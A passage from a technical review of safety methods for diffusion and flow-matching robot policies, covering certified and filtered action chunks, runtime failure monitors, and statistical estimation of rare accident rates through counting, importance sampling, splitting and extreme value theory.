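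The order of selection and filtering mattered most under the effort budget, which limits how hard the robot may push on average. Select-then-filter picks the chunk the critic scored highest and scales it down to fit the budget, so the robot executes a weakened chunk that the critic never scored. CAST looks for a chunk that already fits, and reached 70%, compared with 46% for select-then-filter. For obstacles, the filter usually adds only a small detour, and the two orders performed about equally well.

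A barrier filter did far better in the CAST study than in the PACS experiments, where it never succeeded on Can. The CAST filter corrects a whole chunk at once, while the PACS one reacts at every control step. The policies and obstacles also differed, so the 4% average that Römer and colleagues measured reflects the particular filter they tested as much as barrier filters in general.

CAST's guarantee does not apply when no sampled chunk passes the certificate. With an obstacle 12 cm in radius, CAST violated the constraint in 32% of rollouts and the filter in 30%. Moroncelli and Roveda link these violations to decisions where no chunk was certified. The robot then executes a correction, which may also fail the certificate. On another task, Square, they found no violations in the 554 rollouts where every executed chunk had passed. For most of the obstacles on Can, the certificate covered only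 the four steps of the chunk, or 0.2 seconds, so a certified chunk can lead to a state from which the policy rarely samples another certified chunk.

### Building the constraint into the sampling

When nearly all draws are unsafe, selecting among eight of them rarely works. Some methods therefore change how the policy samples to make safe chunks more likely. The simplest is gradient guidance, which nudges the sample at every step to improve a safety score, such as distance from the obstacle. Computing that score requires an estimate of the finished action. Early in sampling, this estimate is still an average of the possible actions. In the post example, that average hits the post, so the gradient may not point towards either route around it.

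Bhattacharya, Kroemer and Tulsiani (2026), in *CS-Pi*, avoid the problem by applying the constraint only to finished chunks. Their method repeats a loop of drawing, projecting and renoising:

1. Draw a chunk from the policy.
2. Project it, meaning find the nearest chunk that satisfies the constraint, and measure the distance d between the two.
3. If d is close to zero, execute the draw.
4. Otherwise, blend the projected chunk with fresh noise: x = n·projection + (1 − n)·noise, with n = k/(k + d).
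5. Run the policy from this blend, starting at τ = n instead of τ = 0, and return to step 2 with the result.

The constant k determines how much noise a given distance adds. A flow-matching policy trains on blends of this form, so it can turn them back into ordinary actions. Suppose the toy policy draws 0.1, which hits the post. The nearest safe action is 0.5, so d = 0.4. With k = 0.4, n is 0.5 and the blend is 0.25 plus half a noise draw. From there, the policy goes right about 69% of the time and left otherwise, and it almost always ends close to an action that people demonstrated. A plain projection would execute 0.5, which nobody demonstrated and which only just misses the post.

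In a simulated task where an arm takes a cube from a shelf with new obstacles around it, CS-Pi succeeded without a collision in 81% of 150 rollouts, compared with 55% for projection alone. Redrawing a chunk up to 100 times until it was safe succeeded in only 35% and needed about 32 times as many network runs as CS-Pi. On a real arm, CS-Pi succeeded in 11 of 20 trials and projection in 8, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

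Bhattacharya and colleagues have no proof that CS-Pi's loop ever reaches a safe draw. If it doesn't within a set number of rounds, the program enforces the constraint by projecting the last draw, and the robot executes the result. In the shelf task, 3.3% of rollouts still ended in a collision, perhaps because a numerical solver only approximates the projection.

BayesFP, from Sirigiri, Zhi and Ramos (2026), in *BayesFP*, only favours the constraint. It aims to sample from a reweighted version of the policy,

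new probability of a ∝ π(a | o)·exp(−λ·J(a)),

where π(a | o) is the policy's own probability, J is a cost such as how far the arm enters an obstacle, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The program denoises several samples side by side and nudges each one towards a lower cost. Each sample also carries a weight that corrects for the error that the nudging introduces, and the program picks the chunk to execute according to the weights. The exponential factor makes unsafe chunks rare but never impossible. If 10% of the policy's chunks collide with J = 1 and the rest have J = 0, then λ = 5 reduces the share of collisions to about 0.07%.

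That figure assumes perfect sampling. For a real sampler, Sirigiri and colleagues prove a bound with an error that shrinks only in proportion to 1/K, where K is the number of samples, and they recommend a K of at least 8 for real-world tasks. Such a bound can't rule out accidents at a rate of one in a thousand. In their experiments, the share of rollouts with a collision fell from 48% to 14% with a V-shaped obstacle in simulation, and from 98% to 6% on a real arm. But in a simulated task of taking mugs off a shelf, the share of time steps in collision rose from 1.1% to 9.9%. The unguided policy never completed that task, so it may have spent less time near the shelf.

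RS-Diffuser is the only one of these designs that aims at the tail itself. Gong (2026), in *RS-Diffuser*, trains a diffusion model to plan future states from recorded episodes, and a critic to predict the whole distribution of rewards that a plan may bring. At each denoising step, the program computes the average of the worst 10% of predicted rewards, which is CVaR with rewards in place of costs, and moves the plan in the direction that raises this average:

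next plan = ordinary denoising step + w·Σ·(gradient of the predicted CVaR) + fresh noise,

where Σ is the variance of the step and w sets the strength of the guidance. An engineer can make the planner more cautious without retraining it. On a simulated running task with expert data, using the worst 5% instead of the worst 20% raised the average of the ten worst episodes from 742 to 826 and lowered the overall mean from 1,463 to 1,361.

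RS-Diffuser's guidance does not block unsafe actions. A simulated four-legged robot that had to walk around a dangerous area still spent an average of 269 time steps per episode inside it, compared with 292 for the next best method and about 1,900 for a diffusion policy that did not account for risk. RS-Diffuser also needs recorded rewards, which most collections of demonstrations lack. Its critic learns the tail from those recordings, so the predicted worst 10% of outcomes leaves out any accident that never occurred in them.

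### Stopping when the draws disagree

All of these designs need someone to describe the danger in advance, as a constraint, a cost function or a reward function. A runtime monitor can avoid this requirement by learning what successful rollouts look like. It raises an alarm when the current rollout departs from them, so that the robot can stop or ask for help.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a method that raises an alarm only if two scores are high at once. The first score measures how unfamiliar the observation is, using a small network trained to copy the output of a fixed random network on observations from successful rollouts. The copy becomes inaccurate on new kinds of observations. The second score measures how much the policy's draws disagree. FIPER samples many action chunks for the same observation,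 sorts the predicted positions at each time step into bins, and computes the entropy, −Σ p·ln p, where p is the share of draws in a bin.

Entropy can be a better warning signal than variance because safe actions can also vary widely. Suppose half the draws pass the post on one side, at −1, and half on the other, at +1. Both routes are safe, but the variance is 1. If the draws instead spread evenly from −1 to 1, many of them hit the post, yet the variance is only 0.33. A monitor that used variance would therefore rate the safe case as riskier. Entropy ranks the two cases correctly, since with bins 0.5 wide it is 0.69 for the two routes and 1.39 for the even spread.

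Entropy only partly solves the problem, because six equally likely and clearly separate ways to stack blocks have an entropy of 1.79, more than the even spread in the post example. Comparing successive decisions has a similar weakness. STAC, an earlier monitor, measures how much the distribution of planned movements changes from one decision to the next, and it tends to react when a policy that could have taken either of two routes settles on one. FIPER prevents some of these false alarms by raising an alarm only when the observation is also unfamiliar.

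Across five tasks, FIPER's best setting caught 91% of failures and cleared 65% of successful rollouts. If the same rates held for a robot that fails in 1% of rollouts, about 1 alarm in 39 would be real. Römer and colleagues prove an upper limit on the rate of false alarms, but the proof doesn't cover this setting. A setting the proof does cover caught 72% of failures and cleared 84% of successes. Neither setting has a proven limit on missed failures, because proving one would require examples of failure.

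In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) name poor sampling from the action distribution as one reason policies fail. Their framework, FAIL-Detect, combines a score learned from successful demonstrations with a threshold that changes over the rollout. The best score they tested uses only the observation. It runs a flow model backwards to turn the observation into a noise vector, and an unusually long vector indicates an unfamiliar scene. Such a score can't distinguish a good draw from a bad one before the robot moves, since both start from the same observation. In one of their examples, the alarm came when a part slipped out of the gripper, which would be too late to prevent damage to a fragile object.

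Measuring disagreement among draws is also a poor way to detect a rare bad one. If 255 of 256 chunks agree and one heads for the glass, the entropy is only about 0.03, far below that of a harmless choice between left and right, but the robot may still execute the bad chunk. To catch it, the program would have to compare the chunk the robot is about to execute with the others, as KeyStone does when it picks a chunk from the largest cluster. Monitors like FIPER instead detect scenes in which the policy's output as a whole is unreliable. Sampling many chunks also takes time. Xu and colleagues measured 1.45 seconds per decision for STAC with 256 chunks, against 0.04 seconds or less for their observation score.

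### What a check depends on

A formal check covers only the harms someone has specified. In Moroncelli and Roveda's tests with a simulated quadrotor, the output filter kept the vehicle out of every no-fly zone but made it crash in 56% of rollouts. A check on the distance between gripper and glass likewise passes an action chunk that tilts a full cup or pushes a neighbouring plate off the table. Each of the physical limits that Fan and colleagues used to rescore benchmarks would need its own function and prediction.

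Even a clearly defined harm can be hard to quantify. PACS allows a moving robot to touch a hand with up to 0.265 joules of kinetic energy if the hand is free to move away, but only 0.014 joules if the robot could trap it. For an arm with an effective mass of 5 kg, those limits correspond to speeds of about 33 and 7 cm per second. The program must therefore correctly determine whether the hand has room to move.

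The check also needs an accurate model of the robot and its surroundings. In simulated trials with a wheeled robot, CAST never violated the constraint when the model was exact, but it did so in up to 38% of rollouts when Moroncelli and Roveda made the motors 30% weaker than the model assumed. In the real-arm trials of CS-Pi, a camera estimated the obstacles' positions only once per rollout, so if an obstacle had moved later, the safe set would have had it in the wrong place.

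Errors of this kind tend to affect every draw in a scene. If the depth camera doesn't detect a glass, every chunk that hits the glass passes the check, and redrawing doesn't help. A check that misses 1% of unsafe chunks on average might miss 1% in every scene, or it might miss all of them in one scene out of a hundred. In the second case, the check doesn't protect a robot that works in that scene all day.

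Editing a chunk also risks taking the policy to states where it has no data. The evidence suggests that this risk depends on the size of the edit. Small detours around obstacles barely reduced the performance of the methods compared with CAST, but heavy scaling to meet the effort budget reduced it sharply. After a rare bad draw in an ordinary scene, the robot can usually draw again instead of editing, because the next draw is almost certainly safe.

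An engineer who relies on a check still has to measure how often it fails. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of unsafe chunks, the engineer needs to test it on about 300 unsafe chunks, and it must catch them all. If 1 chunk in 10,000 is unsafe, ordinary sampling takes about 3 million draws to produce that many, and the engineer needs a way other than the check to identify which ones are unsafe.

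## The view that the failure rate should be measured first

An engineer needs the accident rate with and without a remedy to know whether it has made a robot safer. Suppose a safety filter halves a rate of 1 accident in 1,000 rollouts. The engineer would need about 47,000 rollouts with the filter and 47,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. Most hardware tests of the remedies described so far used 10 to 50 trials per task, far too few to detect such a change.

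Scher, Sadraddini and colleagues (2023) argue in *Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis* that nobody is likely to build a robot that never fails, so anyone who certifies a robot as safe should estimate how often it fails. On this view, engineers should define the unsafe event, measure its probability and only then choose a remedy. The obstacle is that rare events take many rollouts to measure, and most methods in this field aim to reduce that number.

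### Counting failures

The simplest way to measure a failure rate is to run N independent rollouts and count the failures, k. The Clopper–Pearson method then gives an upper limit on the failure probability p. For 95% confidence, the limit is the value of p at which a test would produce k or fewer failures only 5% of the time. With no failures, this condition is

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05,

which makes p about 3/N. Fifty trials without a failure therefore still allow a failure rate of 5.8%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean rollouts, or about 47,000 if one of them fails and 63,000 if two do.

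Even a policy that meets the target will often fail such a test. If the true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, 30,000 rollouts will include at least one failure 78% of the time. To have a 95% chance of no failures, the policy would need a failure rate of about 1 in 585,000.

A test of this size is practical in simulation. At π0's 73 milliseconds per decision, 30,000 rollouts of 100 decisions need about two and a half days of network time on one graphics card. Testing to a target of 1 in a million would take 250 days. On a real arm, 30,000 one-minute rollouts would take three weeks without a pause, and someone would have to reset the scene after each. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) estimated the rate of a rarer failure, a simulated lunar lander missing its landing pad, at 5.6 in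 10 million. The estimate took 2 billion simulations and 520 days of sampling time.

In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) turn the Clopper–Pearson limit into an acceptance test for policies that a buyer can run but not inspect. A rollout counts as a failure if the policy doesn't complete the task or exceeds a safety budget, so a policy can't pass by stopping early. They ran 10,000 simulated rollouts per setting and used 90% confidence, corrected for testing nine settings. A policy passed if the upper limit on its failure rate was 5% or less. One policy for a simulated car failed in 4.6% of rollouts but didn't pass, because its limit was 5.1%. A policy for a four-legged robot never exceeded the safety budget in 10,000 rollouts, which puts the upper limit on its rate of doing so at about 4 in 10,000.

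The results also depended heavily on the test conditions and the definition of failure. A policy that steered a simulated robot to a goal failed in 2.9% of rollouts with exact sensors and in 38.9% after GS and colleagues added sensor noise scaled to 5% of the measurement range. When they cut the safety budget for the four-legged robot from 100 to 25, the average upper limit on its failure rate under small disturbances rose from 3% to 80%. These were ordinary reinforcement learning policies, but the method only counts outcomes, so it would work equally well for a diffusion policy.

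The limit is valid only if the rollouts are independent, each with a fresh start state, fresh noise and a fresh environment. If an engineer runs 300 noise draws from each of 100 start states, the resulting 30,000 rollouts are not independent. If the robot always fails from one start state in 1,000, this test has a 90% chance of missing the problem.

### The rates that safety standards require

Industrial safety standards do set numerical limits on failure rates, but for a different kind of failure. According to IFA (2017), the German accident insurers' research institute, ISO 13849-1 covers the safety-related parts of a machine's control system. These parts perform safety functions, such as stopping a robot that moves too fast. The standard grades them from performance level a to e by their average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. At level d, that probability is between 1 in 10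 million and 1 in a million, according to the 2006 figures in Keyence's *PL (Performance Level)*.

ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, was last revised in February 2025 (Freda and Pera, 2025). Safety functions previously had to meet at least performance level d with a two-channel design called Category 3. According to KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, the revision also accepts two alternatives based on SIL 2, a grade from a related standard. One limits dangerous failures to 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one in about 260 years of continuous operation.

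Showing that a single unit meets that standard would take about 770 years of testing without a failure. Engineers therefore calculate the rate from the design of the control system. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026) explains how to do this with Markov models, which describe how a system moves between working and failed states.

These limits apply to safety functions, not to a learned policy's behaviour at its task. A policy could press a cup into the table until the cup breaks while every safety function works as designed. A policy with one accident per 10,000 one-minute rollouts has 0.006 accidents per hour. This is about 13,500 times the limit for a safety function, but it doesn't breach that limit. The policy's failure rate still matters because it determines how often a safety function has to act, and because any harm that no safety function covers will occur at the policy's own rate.

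### Sampling dangerous noise more often

Plain counting is inefficient because nearly every noise draw is harmless. Importance sampling draws dangerous noise more often than it normally occurs and gives each draw a weight to correct for this. If φ(z) is the normal density of the noise and ψ(z) is the density the program draws from, called the proposal, the estimate from N draws is

p̂ = (1/N) Σ wᵢ·Fᵢ, with wᵢ = φ(zᵢ)/ψ(zᵢ).

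Here Fᵢ is 1 if rollout i fails and 0 if it doesn't. A draw that the proposal makes ten times as likely as usual gets a weight of one tenth. The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every draw that can lead to failure.

Suppose a robot presses into the table whenever the noise for one movement channel averages more than 1.0 over the 16 time steps of a chunk. Let x be the sum of the 16 noise values divided by 4. Then x has a standard normal distribution, and the robot fails when x exceeds 4, which has a probability p of 3.2 in 100,000. Estimating p by plain sampling with N samples gives a relative error of √((1 − p)/(pN)), as Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) show in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 3 million samples.

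With importance sampling, the program adds 1 to each of the 16 numbers, which moves the mean of x from 0 to 4. About half the draws now cause a failure. The ratio of the two densities gives the weight

w = exp(8 − 4x),

which is about 3 in 10,000 at x = 4 and 6 in a million at x = 5. For failing draws, the average of w² is e¹⁶·Φ(−8) = 5.5 × 10⁻⁹, with other draws counting as zero. Dividing by p² and subtracting 1 gives 4.5, and the squared relative error is 4.5/N. An error of 10% therefore takes only about 450 draws, one seven-thousandth of the number for plain sampling.

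Generative policies suit this method well. The weight depends only on the density of the noise, which is known exactly, and not on the probability of the resulting action, which is difficult to compute for a diffusion policy. The noise distribution is also the same in every scene, which satisfies a condition that Scher and colleagues place on the random inputs in their method.

The difficulty is choosing the proposal. Suppose the robot also fails when x is below −4, perhaps because it lifts the arm into a shelf. The shifted proposal is centred eight standard deviations from that region, so no realistic sample would include it. The estimate would be half the true value, and the engineer could not detect the error from the spread of the results. If the engineer shifts the noise by 4 in a direction unrelated to the failure, reducing the error to 10% takes about 3 × 10¹³ draws, far more than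 plain sampling needs. One protection is to take a tenth of the draws from the original normal distribution, a technique called defensive importance sampling. No weight can then exceed 10, so even a useless proposal needs at most ten times as many draws as plain sampling.

In *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025) train a normalizing flow, an invertible network that turns Gaussian noise into outcomes like a simulator's, and search the noise space for failures. This makes separate failure regions easier to find, because outcomes can form clusters with almost nothing between them, while the noise forms one round cloud that a simple proposal distribution can explore. They report better coverage of failures from fewer samples. However, they define the failure region from failures in the training data or from an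 engineer's knowledge, so the estimate may omit kinds of failure that neither includes.

Noise values near the mean can also be dangerous. In the toy policy that passes a post on the left or right, the noise values that lead to a collision lie within about 0.0001 of zero, where the normal density is highest. Shifting the noise distribution away from zero would make these collisions rarer in the sample, so the proposal distribution has to concentrate on a narrow range around zero.

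### Long tasks

The worked example has only one dangerous draw, but a rollout has many decisions, and the rollout's weight is the product of the weights for all of them. If the program shifts the noise by a vector of length 1 at each of 50 decisions, the average squared weight is e for each decision and e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, for the whole rollout. The average weight is still 1, but half of all rollouts have a weight below e⁻²⁵, which is about 1 in 70 billion. In any practical sample, nearly every rollout adds almost nothing to the estimate, and the estimate is usually far too low.

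A common diagnostic is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which equals N when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates. It can't detect a failure region that the proposal never samples.

One remedy is to learn a proposal distribution from the rollouts. Golden ticket search uses the cross-entropy method to find good noise, and the same method can find dangerous noise if rollouts are scored on a graded measure of severity, such as contact force. In each round, the program fits the next proposal to the weighted noise samples from the worst 10% of rollouts. Once more than 10% of the rollouts exceed the real failure limit, it fits the proposal to all of those failures instead, then estimates the failure probability from the weighted rollouts.

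In the example with x > 4, a proposal's adjustable mean would move from 0 to about 1.8, then 3.3, then 4.2 in three rounds. Corso and colleagues extended the method to sequences of decisions by training a network to choose the proposal based on the current state. They also combined several proposals so that each could cover a different kind of failure. On a simulated inverted pendulum, which can fall to either side, their method used fewer samples than plain sampling and gave more accurate estimates.

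The program can also leave most of the decisions alone. Suppose that each of the 50 decisions has the same 3.2 in 100,000 chance of a ruinous draw, and that one such draw is enough to break a glass. In each rollout, the program picks one decision at random and shifts only that draw by 4. The weight is then

w = 1 / [(1/50) Σₖ exp(4xₖ − 8)],

where xₖ is the value of x at decision k. A 10% error again takes about 450 rollouts, compared with 63,000 for plain sampling. In a real task, only the few decisions near the glass are likely to matter, so the program should favour those.

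He, Tian and colleagues (2026) do something similar with terrain in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*. They simulate the Go2, a four-legged robot. At each step, a small network scores the risk of 10,000 possible bumps and dips in the ground. The program is more likely to choose the risky ones only if the highest score exceeds 0.3 and the weight accumulated so far is within limits. Otherwise it chooses the terrain uniformly at random.

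If the simulator can start from any state, the program can study the risky moments separately. In *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) use a small pilot sample to estimate how strongly the randomness at each state affects the conditional value at risk, then draw most samples where this effect is largest. On CliffWalking, a simple grid task, their method reduced the mean squared error by 76% compared with complete rollouts using the same amount of simulation. A small pilot can miss a rare but serious outcome, so they recommend also sampling the states the policy visits most often.

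Multilevel splitting avoids weights altogether by dividing a rare event into a series of more common ones. The program runs a batch of rollouts, keeps the noise from the worst 10% and makes slightly altered copies of it. If Z is all the noise in a rollout, a copy is

Z′ = √(1 − β²)·Z + β·(fresh noise),

where β sets the size of the change. This formula preserves the normal distribution. The program keeps the copy only if its cost is still above the current level, then raises the level so that 10% of the new batch exceeds it. A probability of 3.2 in 100,000 takes four such levels and a final one that 32% of rollouts pass, since 0.1⁴ × 0.32 = 0.000032. If the copies became fully independent of the originals, about 19,000 rollouts would give a 10% error.

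In practice the copies stay similar to the originals, so the batch may end up with only one kind of failure. Delecki and colleagues warn that such methods struggle when there are many random inputs, and π0 draws 160,000 random numbers in 100 decisions.

Splitting and the cross-entropy method also need a score that rises gradually as the noise becomes more dangerous. In the toy policy, nearly every draw gives an action of almost exactly +1 or −1, so an engineer can't tell from the action which draws came close to hitting the post. The engineer could instead rank the draws by the sample halfway through the ten Euler steps, when it still varies smoothly with the noise.

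### What existing studies have varied

The number of rollouts limits how well a study can estimate the failure rate. The choice of what to vary also limits the estimate, because it covers only the sources of chance that the study varies.

| Study | System | What varied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delecki and colleagues | pendulum, car, lunar lander and F-16, all simulated | motor and sensor disturbances |
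| Kruse and colleagues | simulated wheeled robot, racecar and F-16 | the robot's dynamics, the racecar's recorded outcomes, the F-16's start state |
| He and colleagues | simulated Go2 | bumps and dips in the ground |
| He and colleagues | real arm with π0.5 | position of the objects |
| Yang and colleagues | two language models | the model's own choice of words |

In the Go2 study, the original policy failed an estimated 3.58 times in 10,000, based on 119,990 rollouts. Plain sampling would have produced about 43 failures in that many rollouts. With the risky terrain, at least 681 failed, which gave He and colleagues much more to learn from. They then trained a second policy on dangerous terrain and had it take over when the predicted risk was high. The failure rate fell to 1.47 in 10,000. People who favor measuring first want this kind of comparison, although He and colleagues count getting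 stuck and running out of time as failures, as well as falls and hard collisions.

Their real arm tried to pick up a banana in 50 trials that favoured difficult object positions. The weighted failure rate was 11.2% for the original policy (95% interval 6.2–16.7%) and 3.7% for the improved system (1.3–6.6%). The effective sample size was only 12.4. π0.5 also draws random noise, but the study neither favoured dangerous noise nor measured what share of the failures it caused. He and colleagues caution that their test scenes may not match real use and that their results are not a safety certification.

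The closest parallel to a robot policy's noise comes from language models, which choose each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a predicted distribution. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often the model produces a specified rare output. They sample from a copy of the model whose parameters are changed slightly by gradient descent to make that output more likely, while a penalty keeps the copy close to the original. The importance weights multiply over the tokens, as they do over a robot's decisions, so the penalty grows when the effective sample size falls.

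Yang and colleagues tested more than 300 events, some as rare as 1 in a billion, whose probabilities they could check independently. For one group of events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the training of the proposal. With 128 samples each on GPT-2 Small, the 95th-percentile error for events this rare averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16. Estimates this rough can distinguish 1 in a billion from 1 in a million, but they can't show that a remedy has halved the rate. Yang and colleagues motivate the work with AI agents that might delete a database, but they tested only two small language models.

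### A procedure for a policy's own noise

None of these studies estimates rare failures over the noise of a diffusion or flow policy. The existing methods could do so as follows:

1. The engineer makes the simulation repeatable, so that the start state, the noise vectors and the environment's random numbers fully determine a rollout. For DDPM, the noise vectors must include the noise added at every denoising step.
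2. The engineer chooses a graded cost. Scher and colleagues use a score that measures how close a rollout comes to breaking a rule. For a rule that the gripper must stay 2 cm from a glass, it would be the smallest margin at any moment.
3. A few thousand plain rollouts show which decisions come before high costs and which noise directions raise the cost. The channel averages that push the robot the same way in every scene are natural directions to try first.
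4. The cross-entropy method fits a proposal that changes the noise only at those decisions and in those directions. A tenth of the rollouts use normal noise throughout, so no weight exceeds 10.
5. The engineer fixes the proposal, runs new rollouts and computes the weighted failure rate. If the start state and the environment vary as usual, their densities cancel out of the weights and the result is the overall failure probability p. With a fixed start state s₀, the result is p(s₀).
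6. The engineer repeats the estimate with a milder limit that about 1% of rollouts exceed, and compares it with plain sampling. Starting over with a different proposal also helps, because two proposals that find different kinds of failure reveal that each has missed something.

A rollout's noise consists of thousands of numbers, and nobody knows how many of them matter for accidents. If a bad chunk depends on only a few directions in the noise, as the work on directional bias suggests, the procedure could be very efficient. If it depends on a complicated combination that changes with every camera image, the proposal may do no better than normal noise.

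### Extrapolating from near misses

Extreme value theory offers a way to estimate the probability of an accident that hasn't happened in any rollout. It relies on a mathematical result that, for many distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold u approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. For a cost C, such as peak contact force, this gives

P(C > c) ≈ P(C > u)·(1 + ξ(c − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

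Here σ sets the scale of the tail and ξ sets its shape. If ξ is positive, very large costs are relatively common. If ξ is zero, the tail falls off exponentially, and if ξ is negative, the cost has a maximum.

Suppose that the force exceeds 100 newtons in 100 of 10,000 rollouts, by 20 newtons on average, and never reaches 200. The probability of exceeding 200 newtons then depends strongly on ξ:

| Shape ξ | Estimated probability |
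| --- | --- |
| −0.2 | 1 in 780,000 |
| 0 | 1 in 15,000 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 5,800 |

With 100 values above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1. If the best estimate of ξ is zero, the data are compatible with all three rows, which differ by a factor of more than 100. If 10,000 rollouts produce no force above 200 newtons, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the rate of such forces is 1 in 3,300. This limit requires no assumption about the shape of the tail.

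A lower threshold would give more data, but Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) explain in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* that the Pareto approximation might not hold there. They add that the true tail can differ from a Pareto distribution even when a statistical test doesn't reject the Pareto fit. In *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that a Pareto distribution fitted the tail of the safety cost in simulated tasks better than a normal distribution did. Both papers use the fit to train more cautious policies, which needs less accuracy than certifying an accident rate.

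Extrapolation fails if the accident has a different cause from the near misses. Suppose that gripping an object produces forces of up to 60 newtons, and that in 1 of 50,000 rollouts the arm hits the table with 400 newtons. A sample of 10,000 rollouts has an 82% chance of containing no such collision. A curve fitted to a sample without one describes the variation in grip force, which is unrelated to hitting the table.

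For sudden contact, the smallest distance between the arm and the table is a better measure than force, because it shrinks gradually before a collision. Extrapolating to zero distance would estimate how often contact occurs, though not how hard it is. This method fails if the policy jumps between two routes, as the toy policy does. Nearly all of the toy policy's rollouts pass the post at a comfortable distance, and the few collisions come from a narrow range of noise that produces almost no near misses.

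### The simulator's error

All the methods for very rare events need thousands of rollouts, so in practice they estimate the failure rate of a simulated robot. Many accidents involve contact, which simulators model only roughly. Suppose something the simulator doesn't model, such as a cable catching on the gripper, happens in 1 of 1,000 real rollouts, and a tenth of those rollouts end in an accident. The real accident rate is then at least 1 in 10,000, even if the simulated rate is 1 in a billion.

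A simulated rate can still help engineers choose between remedies if the simulator's errors affect the remedies about equally. A proposal distribution from simulation can also reduce the number of hardware trials. The importance weights depend only on the noise, so engineers can run the real robot with the same dangerous noise, perhaps with a padded object in place of the glass. This would measure real failures caused by known kinds of bad draw. It wouldn't help with the cable, because the simulation couldn't show any link between the noise and the cable's movements.

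Evidence about hazards the simulator doesn't model has to come from ordinary hardware rollouts, where N rollouts without a failure again put an upper limit of about 3/N on the failure rate. A lower figure from the simulator doesn't justify a stronger claim unless separate evidence shows that the simulator is accurate to the same degree.

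## How much of a robot's failure rate comes from the noise

A failure rate doesn't show what causes the failures. A robot that misjudges certain scenes will fail in them with almost any noise draw, so removing or choosing the noise helps little. If the robot instead fails because of bad draws in scenes it can usually handle, those changes could prevent most of its failures. There is evidence for both causes, though nearly all of it counts failed tasks rather than unsafe events.

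### Splitting the variance

Let Y be 1 if a rollout fails and 0 if it doesn't. As before, p(s₀) is the failure probability from start state s₀, and p is its average over start states. The law of total variance splits the variance of Y into two parts:

p(1 − p) = Var[p(s₀)] + E[p(s₀)(1 − p(s₀))].

The first part is variation between scenes, and the second is variation between draws in the same scene. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) use the same split for language models, with test questions in place of scenes.

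The split can also be computed from pairs of rollouts. Two rollouts from the same scene have different outcomes with probability 2E[p(s₀)(1 − p(s₀))], and two from randomly chosen scenes do so with probability 2p(1 − p). The noise's share of the variance is the first probability divided by the second. It is 0% if the robot always fails in half the scenes and never in the rest, and 100% if it fails half the time in every scene. Strictly, this ratio is an upper limit on the share due to sampling noise, because outcomes within a scene also vary with sensor noise, slipping objects and anything else that changes between rollouts.

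Comparing average success rates doesn't show how much of a robot's failure rate comes from the noise. In *De-Diffusing WAMs* (2026), fixing the video noise of world-action models changed average success by at most 2.4 percentage points in eight tests, although individual rollouts could still change from success to failure. If a robot succeeds in half the scenes with one noise vector and in the other half with another, the two averages are equal even though the noise determines every outcome. Comparisons of average success between zero noise and random noise have the same limitation.

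### Five scenes, repeated

An appendix of *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* comes closest to directly measuring how much noise contributes to failure. The researchers ran NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 on a simulated task of moving an object from a cabinet to a counter, using five fixed scenes and varying only the action noise. They tested two checkpoints (saved versions of the policy), from epochs 20 and 80 of training, and repeated the whole test ten times for each of six trial counts.

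Since the scenes never changed, only the variation within scenes could move the average success rate from one repetition to the next. With N trials in total, the squared standard deviation of that average is E[p(s₀)(1 − p(s₀))]/N. Multiplying it by N therefore gives the within-scene variance:

| Trials per scene | Total trials N | Epoch 20: std. dev. (points) | Epoch 20: N × variance | Epoch 80: std. dev. (points) | Epoch 80: N × variance |
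| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 50 | 2.2 | 0.024 | 4.8 | 0.115 |
| 20 | 100 | 1.2 | 0.014 | 2.6 | 0.068 |
| 30 | 150 | 1.0 | 0.015 | 2.1 | 0.066 |
| 40 | 200 | 1.1 | 0.024 | 1.9 | 0.072 |
| 50 | 250 | 0.8 | 0.016 | 1.7 | 0.072 |
| 100 | 500 | 0.8 | 0.032 | 1.0 | 0.050 |

The averages are about 0.021 at epoch 20 and 0.074 at epoch 80. The checkpoints succeeded in about 39% and 21% of rollouts, respectively, so the total variance p(1 − p) was about 0.24 and 0.16. The noise thus accounts for roughly 9% of the variance at epoch 20 and 45% at epoch 80.

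The paper reports the standard deviations but not this split, and the resulting shares are rough. If the six rows are independent, sampling error alone gives ranges of about 6–13% and 32–68%. The ranges are wider if the researchers reused rollouts between rows. The shares also come from only five scenes, and another five could give quite different results.

A share of 9% means that the scene almost entirely determines the outcome. For example, a robot that succeeded 96% of the time in two of five scenes and 1% in the other three would produce about the same figures as the epoch-20 checkpoint. Better noise could raise that robot's success rate only a little, since it already succeeds nearly every time in two scenes and almost never in the rest.

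The researchers conclude instead that benchmark scores are unreliable. With ten trials per scene, the epoch-80 checkpoint scored anywhere from 12% to 28% in identical tests. Such a spread is possible even if the noise accounts for only a small share of the failure rate. At epoch 20, scores ranged from 34% to 42%, which is still enough to reverse the ranking of two similar policies.

### Scenes where another draw succeeds

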